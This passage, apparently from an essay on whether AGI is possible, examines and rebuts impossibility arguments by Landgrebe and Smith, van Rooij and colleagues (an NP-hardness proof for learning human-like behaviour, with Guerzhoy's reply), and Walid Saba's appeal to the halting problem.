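Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach a pessimistic conclusion without any new physics. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue roughly as follows:

1. An AGI would have to match the abilities of the human mind, which depend on a complex system, the brain and nervous system.
2. Engineers could only achieve this with a mathematical model that reproduced the system's behaviour accurately enough.
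3. No such model is possible, because in a complex system the parts and the ways they interact keep changing.
4. Computers can run only mathematical models, so no computer can be an AGI.

Many complex systems are unpredictable. Forecasters know the equations that govern the air but can't say whether it will rain in Leeds on a particular afternoon three months from now. Yet a climate simulation can produce realistic weather, with storms that form and die out plausibly. Similarly, an AGI would only need to give good answers of its own, not predict what a particular person will say.

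The computer scientist William Rapaport made a related objection in a 2024 review, "Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?" He says that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that AGI is out of reach in practice with today's mathematics, because they haven't ruled out other kinds of theory. He adds that a perfect model of the mind may be unnecessary and might not help.

Trained networks also make the second step doubtful. The developers of an LLM don't write down a model of the brain and run it, and training may produce something that works quite differently from a brain. A few months before ChatGPT came out, Landgrebe and Smith published a book with a chapter on why machines would not master human language. They can still say that fluent conversation isn't mastery, but LLMs now do far more with language than most readers of that chapter would have expected. The argument was meant to apply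 to every computer, so each unexpected success by an LLM is some evidence against it.

### Is learning intelligence from data intractable?

The most precise impossibility claim is about computing time. In 2024 Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues published "Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science". They imagined an engineer who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of limited length that responds to new situations as a person might. The program doesn't have to be good. It only has to beat chance by a small margin:

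P(program's response is human-like) ≥ P(random response is human-like) + ε

They proved that no efficient method can do this for every possible source of examples, assuming a conjecture that most computer scientists believe. "Efficient" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the situations. The proof has three main steps:

1. Consider a different problem. Given examples from an unknown source, decide whether some short program predicts them perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance.
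2. Earlier work had shown that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose answers are quick to check. Most experts think no such method exists.
3. Suppose someone had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If it beat chance, a short program must exist, and if it didn't, none does. That would solve the NP-hard problem quickly.

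A rule can be short and still be very hard to learn from examples. An encryption program, for instance, may take only a few hundred lines and a secret key, but its output looks random to anyone without the key. Someone could collect millions of messages with their encrypted versions and still be unable to encrypt the next one. A method that could efficiently learn *any* short program from examples would break every such cipher.

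Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto replied later in 2024 that the proof unjustifiably assumes the examples could come from any source, even one as scrambled as a cipher. The engineer's examples come from people, and the proof doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and prove that data fitting the definition are hard to learn from. They would also have to account for the inductive biases of particular learning systems, since a system that tends to try the right kinds of rules first can succeed much sooner.

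Hard problems often have easy cases. Finding the shortest tour of a list of cities is NP-hard, and no known method is fast on every list. But in 2006 a team of mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest. Human language also has a lot of structure that a cipher lacks. Words recur, sentences have grammar, and people usually want others to understand them. Children pick up a language from a tiny fraction of its possible sentences.

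The success of LLMs suggests that human text is not a worst case. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem applies even to systems that do only slightly better than chance, yet LLMs respond to a huge variety of questions in ways a person might. Today's systems don't formally contradict the theorem, because it is about how the difficulty grows as situations get larger. But this also weakens the claim about AGI, since people deal with situations of limited size, and a result about growth doesn't show that this size is out of reach.

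Walid Saba makes a similar leap from a general theorem to particular cases in *When Colorless Green DNNs Sleep Furiously in an Unexplainable Fantasy*, published in Communications of the ACM. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Saba concludes that AI can never automate programming, because a test of a new program might run forever. But a coding agent sets a time limit and tries something else if the test exceeds it, as a human programmer would. People write useful software despite Turing's theorem, so the theorem alone doesn't show that a machine can't.

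Van Rooij and colleagues accept the idea that thinking is computation, and think AI programs can help scientists test theories of the mind. They deny only that engineers can produce human-like minds by machine learning in any realistic amount of time. If they're right, the result applies to LeCun's proposed systems as much as to LLMs whenever those systems learn to imitate people. It has less bearing on a system that learns by having Lean check its proofs, because such a system can succeed without behaving like a person.
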